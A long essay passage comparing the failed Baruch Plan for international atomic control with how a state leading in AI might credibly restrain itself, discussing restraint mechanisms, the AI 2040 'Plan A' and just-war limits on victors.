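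A weak point was denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with other isotopes to make it useless in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a determined country could reverse the process, but still relied on it to make licensed power stations safe. Groves and some scientists soon criticised this, and denaturing has never worked as the consultants hoped.

The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs immediately. The United States would hand over information in stages, keeping the details of the bomb's construction until the end. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, estimated that even the information needed to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. The committee doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could finish in five years. The Soviet Union had already begun and needed about three and a half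 more years to finish.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. He kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also made two changes that mattered more to the Soviets.

The first concerned punishment. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said no country should be able to veto it. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for a long debate.

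Baruch's worry about time was reasonable, but abolishing the veto would not have helped much. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of the Security Council's rules. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the United Nations, so it had good reason to value its veto, and Baruch was asking it to make a major concession that would add little to anyone's safety.

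The other change was to the order of the steps. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. He objected that the United States was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

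Suppose three more stages had to succeed after the survey before the United States gave up its bombs, and each had a 70 percent chance of success. The Soviets would be certain to reveal their deposits, but the chance that the United States would then give up its bombs would be only 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could withdraw at an early stage having lost almost nothing.

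Any plan in stages requires someone to go first, and the Acheson-Lilienthal plan also left the American bombs until late, but the risk can be shared more evenly. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed starting with free access for scientists to basic research everywhere. Inspections and the exchange of industrial secrets would follow gradually, and the United States would finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Baruch could also have offered to halt American bomb production during the survey.

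### Gromyko's proposal and the vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons and requiring countries to destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The table compares the three plans.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
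|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| Response to violations | Early warning, with penalties left open | Swift penalties without a veto | National laws, with the veto kept |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a late stage, with no date set | Once control is working | Within three months |

The order of steps in Gromyko's proposal was as one-sided as in Baruch's, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow made the proposal for propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it.

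In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to describe the later negotiations. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. A scientific adviser had just warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November, with Stalin's approval, Molotov added permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, but he put them within the Security Council system, where the veto applied.

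On 30 December 1946, ten of the commission's members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued without result, and by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from them.

### Whether the offer was sincere

The favourable reading is that the United States offered to give up the most powerful weapon in the world and the Soviet Union refused. Nobody was forcing the Americans to make the offer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published between two rounds of arms talks with Moscow, calls the offer an early and serious attempt at control. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal plan believed it could work.

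Stalin almost certainly would have refused better terms too. He had committed himself to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, but added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

The unfavourable reading is that Baruch offered terms he expected Moscow to reject. Zaidi and Dafoe write that historians largely think his team did not try harder to reach a deal because it preferred not to have one, which would leave the United States dominant for decades. They also write that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began a new series of bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.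 *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviets rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

Both readings are partly true, because the American proposal passed from people who wanted an agreement to people who mostly did not. Stalin's likely refusal doesn't settle whether the United States met its duty to offer international control. A landlord who has promised to offer his tenant a house first does not keep that promise by asking ten times its value, even if the tenant turns out to have no money. Baruch asked the Soviets to accept risks that the Americans would not accept themselves.

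There may have been no acceptable terms. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough to prevent an agreement. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed so much about the Soviet Union that Stalin would have seen them as a threat to its survival. If so, the United States could not have had a duty to reach an agreement, but it could still have halted production for a year, as a limited version of Stimson's proposal. Opponents of control argued that the United States needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe while its army was shrinking. A temporary halt would have addressed most of that concern because the United States would have kept its existing bombs.

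American officials also overestimated how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944, Bush and his colleague James Conant had estimated the two allies' head start at four years at most, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Truman, however, believed Groves's estimate of 20 years. When Baruch spoke, the monopoly had a little over three years left, but on Groves's estimate it had about 19, so giving it up seemed to mean losing about six times as many years as it really did.

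Groves based his estimate of how long the American lead would last partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people could check it. A government that wants to know what it owes others needs someone outside the project to judge how long its lead will last. Otherwise the people who would lose the most from sharing control will decide how much the country would give up by sharing it.

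### Calls for threats and preventive war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In 1948 Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, urged the West to press Moscow for a settlement while only the West had the bomb.

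The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further than Churchill, although he had gone to prison in 1918 for his writing against the First World War. He thought a war with atomic bombs on both sides might end civilisation and that only an international authority could prevent one. In 1946 he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to join such an authority, even at the risk of war. In a private letter of May 1948 he accepted that the Soviets might overrun Western Europe in such a war, with terrible results, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting.

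That November, in a speech at Westminster School in London, he said that continued Soviet aggression would leave three possibilities: war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported this as a call for war, which he denied. In a 1959 BBC interview he agreed that he had favoured threatening war. He said that he had expected the Soviets to give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

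Russell's argument is better than most arguments for preventive war, because he wanted to end the monopoly rather than keep it. If atomic war was coming, fighting it while only one side had bombs would have killed fewer people. But his argument works only if the Soviets would have yielded or a later war was close to certain. What we know of Stalin makes it unlikely that they would have yielded. A preventive war in 1948 would certainly have killed millions of people, and the later war it was meant to avert has not happened in almost eighty years, although the Cuban missile crisis shows that Russell's fear of one was not foolish.

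The United States was also much weaker than its monopoly suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe put its stock at around 7 bombs in January 1946, fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. These bombs could destroy cities, but at least in the early years there were far too few to conquer the Soviet Union. The monopoly gave the United States a great advantage, but not a decisive strategic one.

Secrecy was so strict that few people knew how weak the American atomic monopoly was. One military plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 bombs, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him the true number. So at least some of the people who refrained from using the monopoly thought it was stronger than it was, and they deserve some credit because its weakness doesn't fully explain their restraint.

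The government explained its rejection of preventive war in NSC-68, a secret strategy review written for Truman in April 1950. The Soviets had the bomb by then, so the document is only indirect evidence of what officials thought during the monopoly. One practical reason was that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. Another was that the long war that followed would destroy the free institutions in Western Europe that the United States was trying to protect.

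Other reasons were moral. NSC-68 said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". It added that many people, especially abroad, would doubt that the war was just or that the United States had tried in good faith to make peace, so it would be hard to build a decent international order afterwards. The document ruled out preventive war and allowed a first strike only to pre-empt an attack under way or about to begin.

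The sincerity of Baruch's offer matters more if preventive war is permissible only after honest attempts at peace have failed, because an offer made for show does not meet that condition. Russell missed this. He thought Baruch's proposal generous and was willing to threaten war over its refusal, though many Americans would also have refused its terms in the Soviets' place.

The United States did try milder pressure. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and took up Bush's plan for control only after finding that it didn't. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air until the blockade ended. It also sent B-29s to Britain. This was the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, but the ones sent could not carry atomic bombs. These measures fell far short of conquest, and of the four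 duties, this is the one the United States kept best.

### Why the chance did not return

After the Soviet test, both countries built hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful than the first atomic bombs. The world's stock of warheads passed 10,000 by 1959. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall tries to explain why nobody has managed to undo this buildup.

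Rendall's summary of the article, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, begins with the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is fairly easy to control, but people disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, too many institutions depend on it. In 1945, many scientists and some politicians saw the bomb as a danger to everyone's survival, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin apparently never considered the idea.

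Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far worse. Suppose that without them a great war would happen once in 50 years and kill 50 million people, and that with them it would happen once in 200 years and kill a billion. More people would then die in the long run with nuclear weapons, an average of 5 million a year instead of 1 million. But a government in office for five years would have about a 2.5 percent chance of facing a great war instead of 10 percent. Each government would have a selfish reason to keep the weapons, and later generations would suffer most of the harm.

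These figures are invented, and someone who thinks deterrence is more reliable could reverse the result. If a nuclear war happened once in 2,000 years, the average would be half a million deaths a year. Nobody knows the true rate, and each government benefits from assuming it is low. This is a reason to offer control early, before the monopolist and its rivals come to depend on the technology. But the evidence of danger is weakest then, so a monopolist that waits until everyone is convinced will probably wait too long.

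### Where the comparison with AI fails

No country has a monopoly on advanced AI, and China already has many of the people and machines needed to build it. Stimson could propose halting the bomb project because the American government owned it. Companies build most advanced AI, so a president who wanted to make the same offer would first need the power to stop them.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was possible because every bomb needed uranium or thorium, and an authority could try to own the world's supply of both. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but data centres around the world already use them for ordinary business. People can also copy a trained model, unlike a uranium mine. There was hardly any civilian nuclear industry to disrupt in 1946, whereas AI is already part of the economy. An authority that owned all dangerous AI work would have to take over much more, and would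 find it harder to decide which work was dangerous.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that people had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, while the dangers of AI are often harder to picture. An atomic bomb also does not pursue aims of its own, so the United States could be fairly sure that it controlled the weapon it was offering to share. A state that had built a superintelligence might not be. Zaidi and Dafoe think some differences favour agreement today, because the great powers know more about each other than Truman's America and Stalin's Soviet Union did, and their interests are less sharply opposed.

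Additional nuclear weapons also add little to a country's power once it can retaliate after any attack. The Soviet Union therefore did not need to match the size of the American arsenal to end its inferiority. AI has no obvious point at which further advances stop adding much power. If the leader also keeps pulling further ahead, as Amodei thinks it may, its lead might never end.

A state that expected its lead in AI to last would lack the most practical argument for sharing control. Bush, Conant, Stimson and the Chicago scientists could all tell the US government that its atomic monopoly would end, so it was in America's own interest to bargain before then. Without that argument, a state's offer to share control would have to depend much more on what it owed to everyone else.

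## How a leading state could bind itself

Suppose the United States is about to pull decisively ahead in AI and promises China that it won't use its advantage to dominate. This promise faces the commitment problem that can drive a declining state to war. Today China could punish the United States for breaking its word, for example by cutting off rare earths, but Chinese officials know that the promise will be hardest to enforce when American power is greatest.

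*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looks for ways around the problem. It recommends restraint because making a preventive war against the United States less likely would benefit Americans, not because they owe restraint to anyone. Patell and Guest call what the rival fears most "trampling", which means using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten a country's survival. A restrained state would choose not to trample others even if its AI made that easy.

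This standard is lower than non-domination, since a United States that kept its promises could still dictate China's trade policy. Such restraint might prevent a war but leave most of the complaint about domination unanswered.

### How much reassurance is enough

A rival can have reason to hold off from attacking even if it isn't certain that it is safe. Suppose, in a simplified version of the paper's model with invented figures, that China would lose 100 units if it were trampled and 30 if it started a preventive war. China then does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of being trampled below 30 percent.

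China would be trampled only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States is on track to get one, and the United States would use it that way. If China puts these chances at 70, 80 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, the overall chance is about 34 percent, which in this example is high enough for China to attack. If American measures lowered the last figure to 50 percent, the overall chance would fall to 28 percent and China would wait.

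Patell and Guest think such uncertainty makes restraint more practical than it first appears. They are much less hopeful about a rival that is sure that the United States will win and that Washington wants to trample it. The example shows how American progress could turn the first situation into the second. If that progress made China 95 percent sure of each of the first two points, China would have to put the chance of American aggression below about 33 percent, so measures that were enough at first would no longer be enough.

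### Paying to be believed

States often make promises believable by accepting a loss to back them, but the timing of the loss matters. Suppose dominating China is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 30 in a war. To avoid the war, the restrained government would give up as much as 30 in advance, while the aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because peace also gives it time to win the 100. A large sacrifice in advance is therefore no evidence of good intentions.

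A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word works better. If the penalty is greater than 100, even the aggressive government will keep its promise, and China doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other governments punish a liar mainly by refusing to deal with it later, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed them.

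Intentions can change too. A new president may not share the old one's scruples, and the same president may feel differently once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest recommend regular diplomacy partly because it lets a rival keep checking for such changes, though they accept that private assurances are easy to give and prove little.

They also consider escrow, in which the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise not to trample anyone. If the third party returned the assets after five years, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. Their best answer is to place AI chips permanently in a country the United States doesn't control, while letting Americans use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

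The deposit also has to be worth more than the state would gain from domination. A deposit worth 150 would outweigh a gain of 100, but not if AI raised that gain to 1,000. The deposit could grow with the American economy, or include things AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. An aggressive state might also use its new weapons to take the deposit back, but it would then have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time.

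### Limits on the AI itself

A stronger approach would make it impossible for the United States to trample other countries. The United States could build AI without the most threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. It could also build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against another country, even on the government's orders.

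A leading state could start with model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. These could require models to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. This would be a useful signal, but users still find ways to make models do what their developers forbid, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. Controls built into chips might be harder to get around, but could take several years to develop.

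Inspectors would have to establish that the systems they know about can't or won't help with trampling, and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about. To rule out unknown systems, they might have to track most of the computing power in the United States. The Americans would want to hide how their best models work, which would make it harder to check the known systems.

Even perfect inspection of today's models would leave two gaps. An AI doing ordinary research could invent something that the armed forces later use in an attack without any help from AI, and a harmless model could help build a harmful successor. Patell and Guest consider requiring each model to pass its limits on to its successor, but they warn that this could make mistakes permanent. Developers may need to change an AI's aims to correct a fault, and this scheme would deliberately make that difficult.

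### Weapons that can't strike first

A leading state could instead build the limits into its weapons. An "active shield", a weapon that works only in response to an attack, would have to detect whether an attack had happened, so its owner would have a reason to fake one and an enemy would have a reason to hide one. A missile that switches itself off when it enters Chinese airspace needs only its location, which is much easier to check. But such limits would reassure China only if they covered most of the American arsenal and inspectors could rule out secret replacements.

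Another possibility is a system that disables something valuable, such as the power supply to military data centres, when it detects an American first strike. Similarly, under the Iran nuclear agreement of 2015, if a member reported a serious violation, UN sanctions came back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Without such a vote, a false alarm could be disastrous, but a vote would give a dominant state a way to stop the punishment. Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

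### Laws and constitutions

The United States could change its own laws much sooner. A law outlasts the president who signs it, so it partly addresses the worry about changing intentions. Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, but presidents ordered strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its approval. A stricter law could require consultation before any first strike.

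The wording would need care. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before significant combat operations, which it defined as operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Covert action is another gap, because a president can notify only eight senior members of Congress or, in some cases, tell nobody in Congress beforehand.

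Patell and Guest would also tighten oversight of the most secret weapons programmes and appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty. They note that new rules for AI weapons might alarm China by suggesting that such weapons are close. The larger weakness of their proposals is that Congress might support the attack.

### Shared control and allied vetoes

Sharing control with other countries would give them some of the power to restrain the United States. The philosopher William MacAskill weighs the case for building AGI through an international project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). A report in the accompanying series takes as its model Intelsat, which built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. The report argues that Intelsat served the United States and its allies better than an American system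 would have.

Intelsat also gave the allies a collective veto. Under its 1964 agreement, the United States began with about 61 percent of the votes, but major decisions needed the support of members with at least another 12.5 percent. A similar rule for AI would let a few allies together block a reckless American decision. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system, and China would likewise have little reason to feel protected by Japanese or British votes. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that the first AGI project might become a world government in practice and that a coalition of democracies should therefore run it, but a Chinese official could read that as a reason to stop the project.

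A veto would protect allies better if some of the data centres were on their territory, or if they could build advanced AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries it calls bridge powers pool their efforts to build advanced AI, as European countries did with Airbus.

Sharing the benefits is easier for a leader to accept than sharing control. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* favours a company that investors around the world can own a stake in, and argues that this is more practical than a project modelled on Intelsat. In the example above, suppose American AI would bring China benefits worth 20 as long as China was not trampled. China would then wait if the risk of being trampled was below about 42 percent, instead of 30 percent. But a dominant state could cancel the shares or cut off the benefits, so the offer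 makes peace more attractive but doesn't make the leader's promise more reliable.

### A convention before the explosion

MacAskill has also proposed a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion (the proposal is dated January 2026 in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*). The United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once AI crossed a certain threshold. A panel of experts, guided by technical tests and economic indicators, would decide when that had happened. During the pause, delegates would draft treaties on matters such as AI development, new weapons and resources in space. Other countries could attend if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights or commit other hostile acts.

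The timing is the best part of the plan. MacAskill wants the threshold early enough that other countries can still threaten to withhold essential equipment or even to use nuclear weapons. The United States would therefore be bargaining while others still had some leverage over it, whereas *Demonstrating Restraint* is mostly about how the United States could stay bound after they had lost that leverage.

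MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still have the final say under the plan, because he doubts that a more equal convention is politically feasible. He considers the objection that the treaties would have no force, since the United States would soon have all the power. He answers that it might honour them anyway, or agree to put all further development through an international project. The first answer relies on a promise that rivals have reason to doubt, so much depends on the second. A month is also very little time to negotiate such a project, though he would allow extensions and expects governments to do much of the drafting beforehand.

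### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, goes much further. It describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of this "Plan A" on 9 July.

Under the plan, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of the chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two countries raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, then hold it for several years at about the level of the best human experts. Companies must also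 publish their research methods, but not their models' weights.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an arrangement in which new American data centres go to Mongolia, where China could quickly reach them, and new Chinese ones go to Canada. Neither country has to trust the other's intentions, because each can destroy the other's machines. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the computing power they have added. This resembles the escrow of chips in *Demonstrating Restraint*, except that both countries contribute hardware and each keeps its own forces near the other's.

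In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, so most of both countries' physical economies would be lost. China's relative position would even weaken, with its computing power falling from about half of America's to a tenth.

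If nobody carried out the threat, the years of delay would have made the danger worse. Davidson says the plan increases the world's computing power about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. He would rather limit the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly, although he thinks the resulting AI might be harder to understand.

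An essay also called *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling ordinary disputes. In the plan's example, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree to ban it. A government would hesitate to put its economy within a rival's reach without knowing how the two would settle disputes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that even this much structure would improve on the present, and invited better ideas. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the two sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the first declarations of how many chips each has.

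In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and the chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen at about 15 percent.

### Giving up the lead

Many advocates of racing will object that a state which binds itself gives up the lead that made its offer worth accepting. Davidson raises a version of this objection to Plan A, which would let China nearly catch up in computing power and learn the best American methods. If the deal then failed, China might win the race that followed, and he thinks this could end in a single global dictator. He still believes the plan would reduce the danger of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the danger of such a dictatorship.

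The three proposals differ greatly in how much of its lead a state would give up. MacAskill's convention would shorten the lead by a month, and Plan A would eliminate nearly all of it. *Demonstrating Restraint* would let the United States keep its lead and give up only the ability to dominate others with it, although strict limits on what AI may do could also slow useful research.

Patell and Guest also point out that restraint may not need to be permanent. A rival that expects to catch up, or to gain some other advantage, needs protection only until then. An escrow that held for five years might be enough if China expected to catch up in four. The leader would give up the use of a power it was about to lose anyway. Stimson made a similar argument about the atomic bomb.

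An advocate can fairly answer that China might overtake the United States while the United States is still bound. The terms should therefore apply to whichever country is ahead. A reciprocal promise would also be easier to defend to American voters, though Patell and Guest leave open how restraint could work between several countries.

Others would extend the lead first and bargain later. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that the United States develop ways of verifying agreements while extending its lead over China, partly to gain leverage. Kokotajlo agrees that a country has more reason to want a deal when it is falling behind. But it also has more reason to attack before the lead grows, and the leading country has less reason to offer a deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.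 Because Chinese developers build largely on American progress, he expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, so regulating first might shrink the lead less than it seems.

The reply that restraint can be temporary fails if the lead keeps growing. China would be waiting for a change that never came, and a five-year escrow would only postpone the danger. The United States would need limits that it could not remove later, and nobody yet knows how to build or verify such limits.

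## Limits on a state that has won

If nobody can reliably bind a leading state before it wins an AI race, much will depend on what it thinks it is permitted to do afterwards. *Jus post bellum*, the part of just war theory about the aftermath of war, is the obvious source of guidance, though theorists developed it with armed conflict in mind.

### What victors owe the defeated

Kant held that a conquered people keep their freedom. The victor may not turn their country into a colony or make them slaves, because that would be a punishment, and only a superior can punish, whereas states are equals. For the same reason, he thought the victor could not even charge the loser for the cost of the war. *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) also says that no state may interfere by force with another's constitution or government. Kant was harsher towards a state whose conduct would make peace impossible if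 every state copied it. Other states may take away its power to do harm, but they may not divide up its territory.

Walzer's *The Aftermath of War*, an essay written after his book on just wars, describes the classic aim as restoration. The just side restores the prewar borders, and the aggressor pays reparations. The Gulf War of 1991 ended this way, with Kuwait free and Saddam Hussein still in power. In defense of this limit, Walzer asks how many lives the United States and South Korea would have saved by stopping the Korean War once they had driven the North Koreans back over the old border. He makes an exception for regimes that are aggressive or murderous by nature, such as Hitler's, which nobody thought the Allies could leave in power in return for reparations.

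Orend asks for more than restoration. The Carnegie Council's *Justice after War* (2002) quotes his view that a just war should create a "more secure possession of rights". His 2005 entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes these principles for a settlement:

- It secures the rights whose violation justified the war.
- Its terms are public and proportionate, and do not serve as revenge.
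- It discriminates between leaders, soldiers and civilians, and spares civilians punitive measures such as sweeping sanctions.
- Leaders of an aggressor state face fair public trials, as do soldiers on any side who committed war crimes.
- The aggressor may have to pay compensation, but keeps enough to rebuild.
- The victor may rehabilitate the aggressor's institutions, in proportion to how bad they were.

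Orend permits the punishment and the payments that Kant ruled out, because he thinks a state that commits aggression forfeits its rights.

In *Jus Post Bellum* (2004), the political scientist Gary Bass argues that a victor's main duty is usually to leave as soon as possible. It has no right to set up a puppet government or remake a country for its own profit. A war that aims to transform the enemy is likely to become a total war, since the victor must conquer a country before remaking it. Bass makes an exception for genocidal states, which he thinks the victor has a duty to rebuild, because stopping a genocide and then leaving the killers in charge would defeat the purpose of the war.

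### Germany, Japan and the law of occupation

Some of these limits are also law. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupier to restore public order while respecting the country's existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 lets the occupier make rules it needs to govern in an orderly way, protect its forces and meet its duties under the convention. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia explains that occupation is provisional and does not make the occupier sovereign.

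At a 2008 meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross, experts agreed that these rules give an occupier very broad authority. But the meeting's report sets out a widely held view that an occupier may not make reforms that the legitimate government could not reverse afterwards. This test is useful because it can be applied without deciding whether a reform is an improvement. However, neither treaty limits how long an occupation may last, so an occupier can apparently stay for as long as it thinks its military interests require. *Preoccupied with occupation* adds that many occupiers and scholars have tried to rationalise exceptions to the ban on changing a country's laws.

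The occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945 are the hard cases for limiting what a victor may do, because the Allies changed both countries so extensively and most people are glad they did. The Allies abolished the Nazi party and the state of Prussia. American officials drafted a constitution for Japan in about a week, with articles renouncing war and giving women equal rights.

Lawyers have defended the two occupations differently. Germany had no government left, so many argued that rules meant to protect an ousted government's return no longer applied. Japan still had a government, but it had accepted surrender terms that called for democratic reform. Those terms also promised that the occupiers would leave once the Japanese had freely chosen a peaceful government. The argument that Japan consented is weak, since the Allies had threatened it with "prompt and utter destruction" if it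 refused.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer thought that only Nazi Germany, and not Japan, had given its enemies a right to rebuild it. Bass doubts this, given how many people Japanese forces murdered in Nanjing and elsewhere. Walzer later defended Japan's constitution as legitimate because it created a democracy and could be amended, though he admits that equality between the sexes had no place in Japanese political culture at the time.

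The Japanese did not change a word of their postwar constitution for its first 75 years. That may show that they approved of it, or only that amendment is difficult, since it takes two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a referendum. The occupiers' departure in 1952, after less than seven years, is better evidence that the occupation was just. But American bases stayed under a security treaty signed on the same day as the peace treaty, and Walzer counts a claim to permanent bases as a sign that an occupation has gone wrong.

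### Winning without a war

Suppose the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage over China without fighting. The law of occupation would not apply, because it covers territory that a hostile army controls. But the moral principles behind it might still apply.

The main reason to think that a victor's duties after a war also apply to the winner of an AI race is that the loser is equally at the winner's mercy. If the Americans won, the Chinese would be as unable to resist as the Germans were in 1945, however the Americans had gained their power. Walzer treats justice after a war as independent of whether the war itself was just, which suggests that what a victor owes does not depend on how it won. Kant's reasoning applies even more easily. If a people keep their freedom after their government has fought and lost a war, they should also keep it when another country has only developed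 AI faster.

The main objection is that several of the principles depend on wrongdoing. In Orend's theory, victors may try an aggressor's leaders, demand compensation and reform its institutions because the aggressor has forfeited its rights. A country that merely lost a race has attacked nobody, so it is not liable to any of this. The winner may also argue that it has no duties to the loser. Walzer observes that obligations after a war fall on the states that acted. When Vietnam overthrew the murderous Khmer Rouge government in Cambodia, it became responsible for order there, while China, which had stood by, did not. On this view, an American government that had never invaded China would have no duty to provide police, food and schools there.

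This second argument is sound, but it removes only the victor's special permissions, not the loser's protections. The ban on enslaving or exploiting a defeated people applies even when their state was guilty, so it must also apply when their state was innocent. A state that wins an AI race is therefore permitted to do less to its rival than the Allies did to Germany. It can also acquire positive duties without invading. If hospitals in other countries came to depend on American AI, for instance, the United States could not fairly switch it off without notice.

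Bass thinks a military victor seldom needs to remake its enemy, because the war has already worn down the enemy's forces. But a country that has lost an AI race still has its researchers and factories, and perhaps nuclear weapons, so the winner can argue that the danger is not over, which a military victor usually cannot.

### When the licence runs out

If an emergency permitted the race, the permission should end when the danger does. Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the tests of necessity and proportionality to the idea that harm is bad in itself, so anyone who causes it needs a good that outweighs it. The entry applies the tests to continuing a war as well as to starting one. Once a state has averted the danger, no good remains to outweigh further harm. That is why Walzer thought Britain's permission to bomb cities had expired years before the war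 ended.

Prisoners of war are a helpful comparison. A state may hold captured soldiers while the fighting continues, but when it stops for good, Bass says, they become ordinary citizens of another country and have to go home. The captor may not keep holding them, even if it is not yet satisfied that they are harmless.

An AI race has no armistice, so it is harder to say when the danger has passed. The danger in the racing argument was that China would gain a decisive advantage. If the United States has one, China does not, and the emergency seems to be over. The winner will answer that China could resume the race as soon as the Americans relaxed. This may be true, but it justifies only the controls needed to keep China from doing so, and how strict they must be depends largely on time.

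Suppose, with invented figures, that China would need 24 months to turn a secret project into a serious threat. Inspectors would notice the project after 6 months and the United States would need another 6 to respond, leaving a year to spare, so a ban on Chinese AI research would be unnecessary. Without inspectors, the United States might notice only after 20 months and respond after 26, two months too late. It could then justify some restrictions, but only if China refused inspectors. If better AI cut the 24 months to 10, the United States would respond too late even with inspectors, and it could reasonably ask for a limit on chips as well as inspections.

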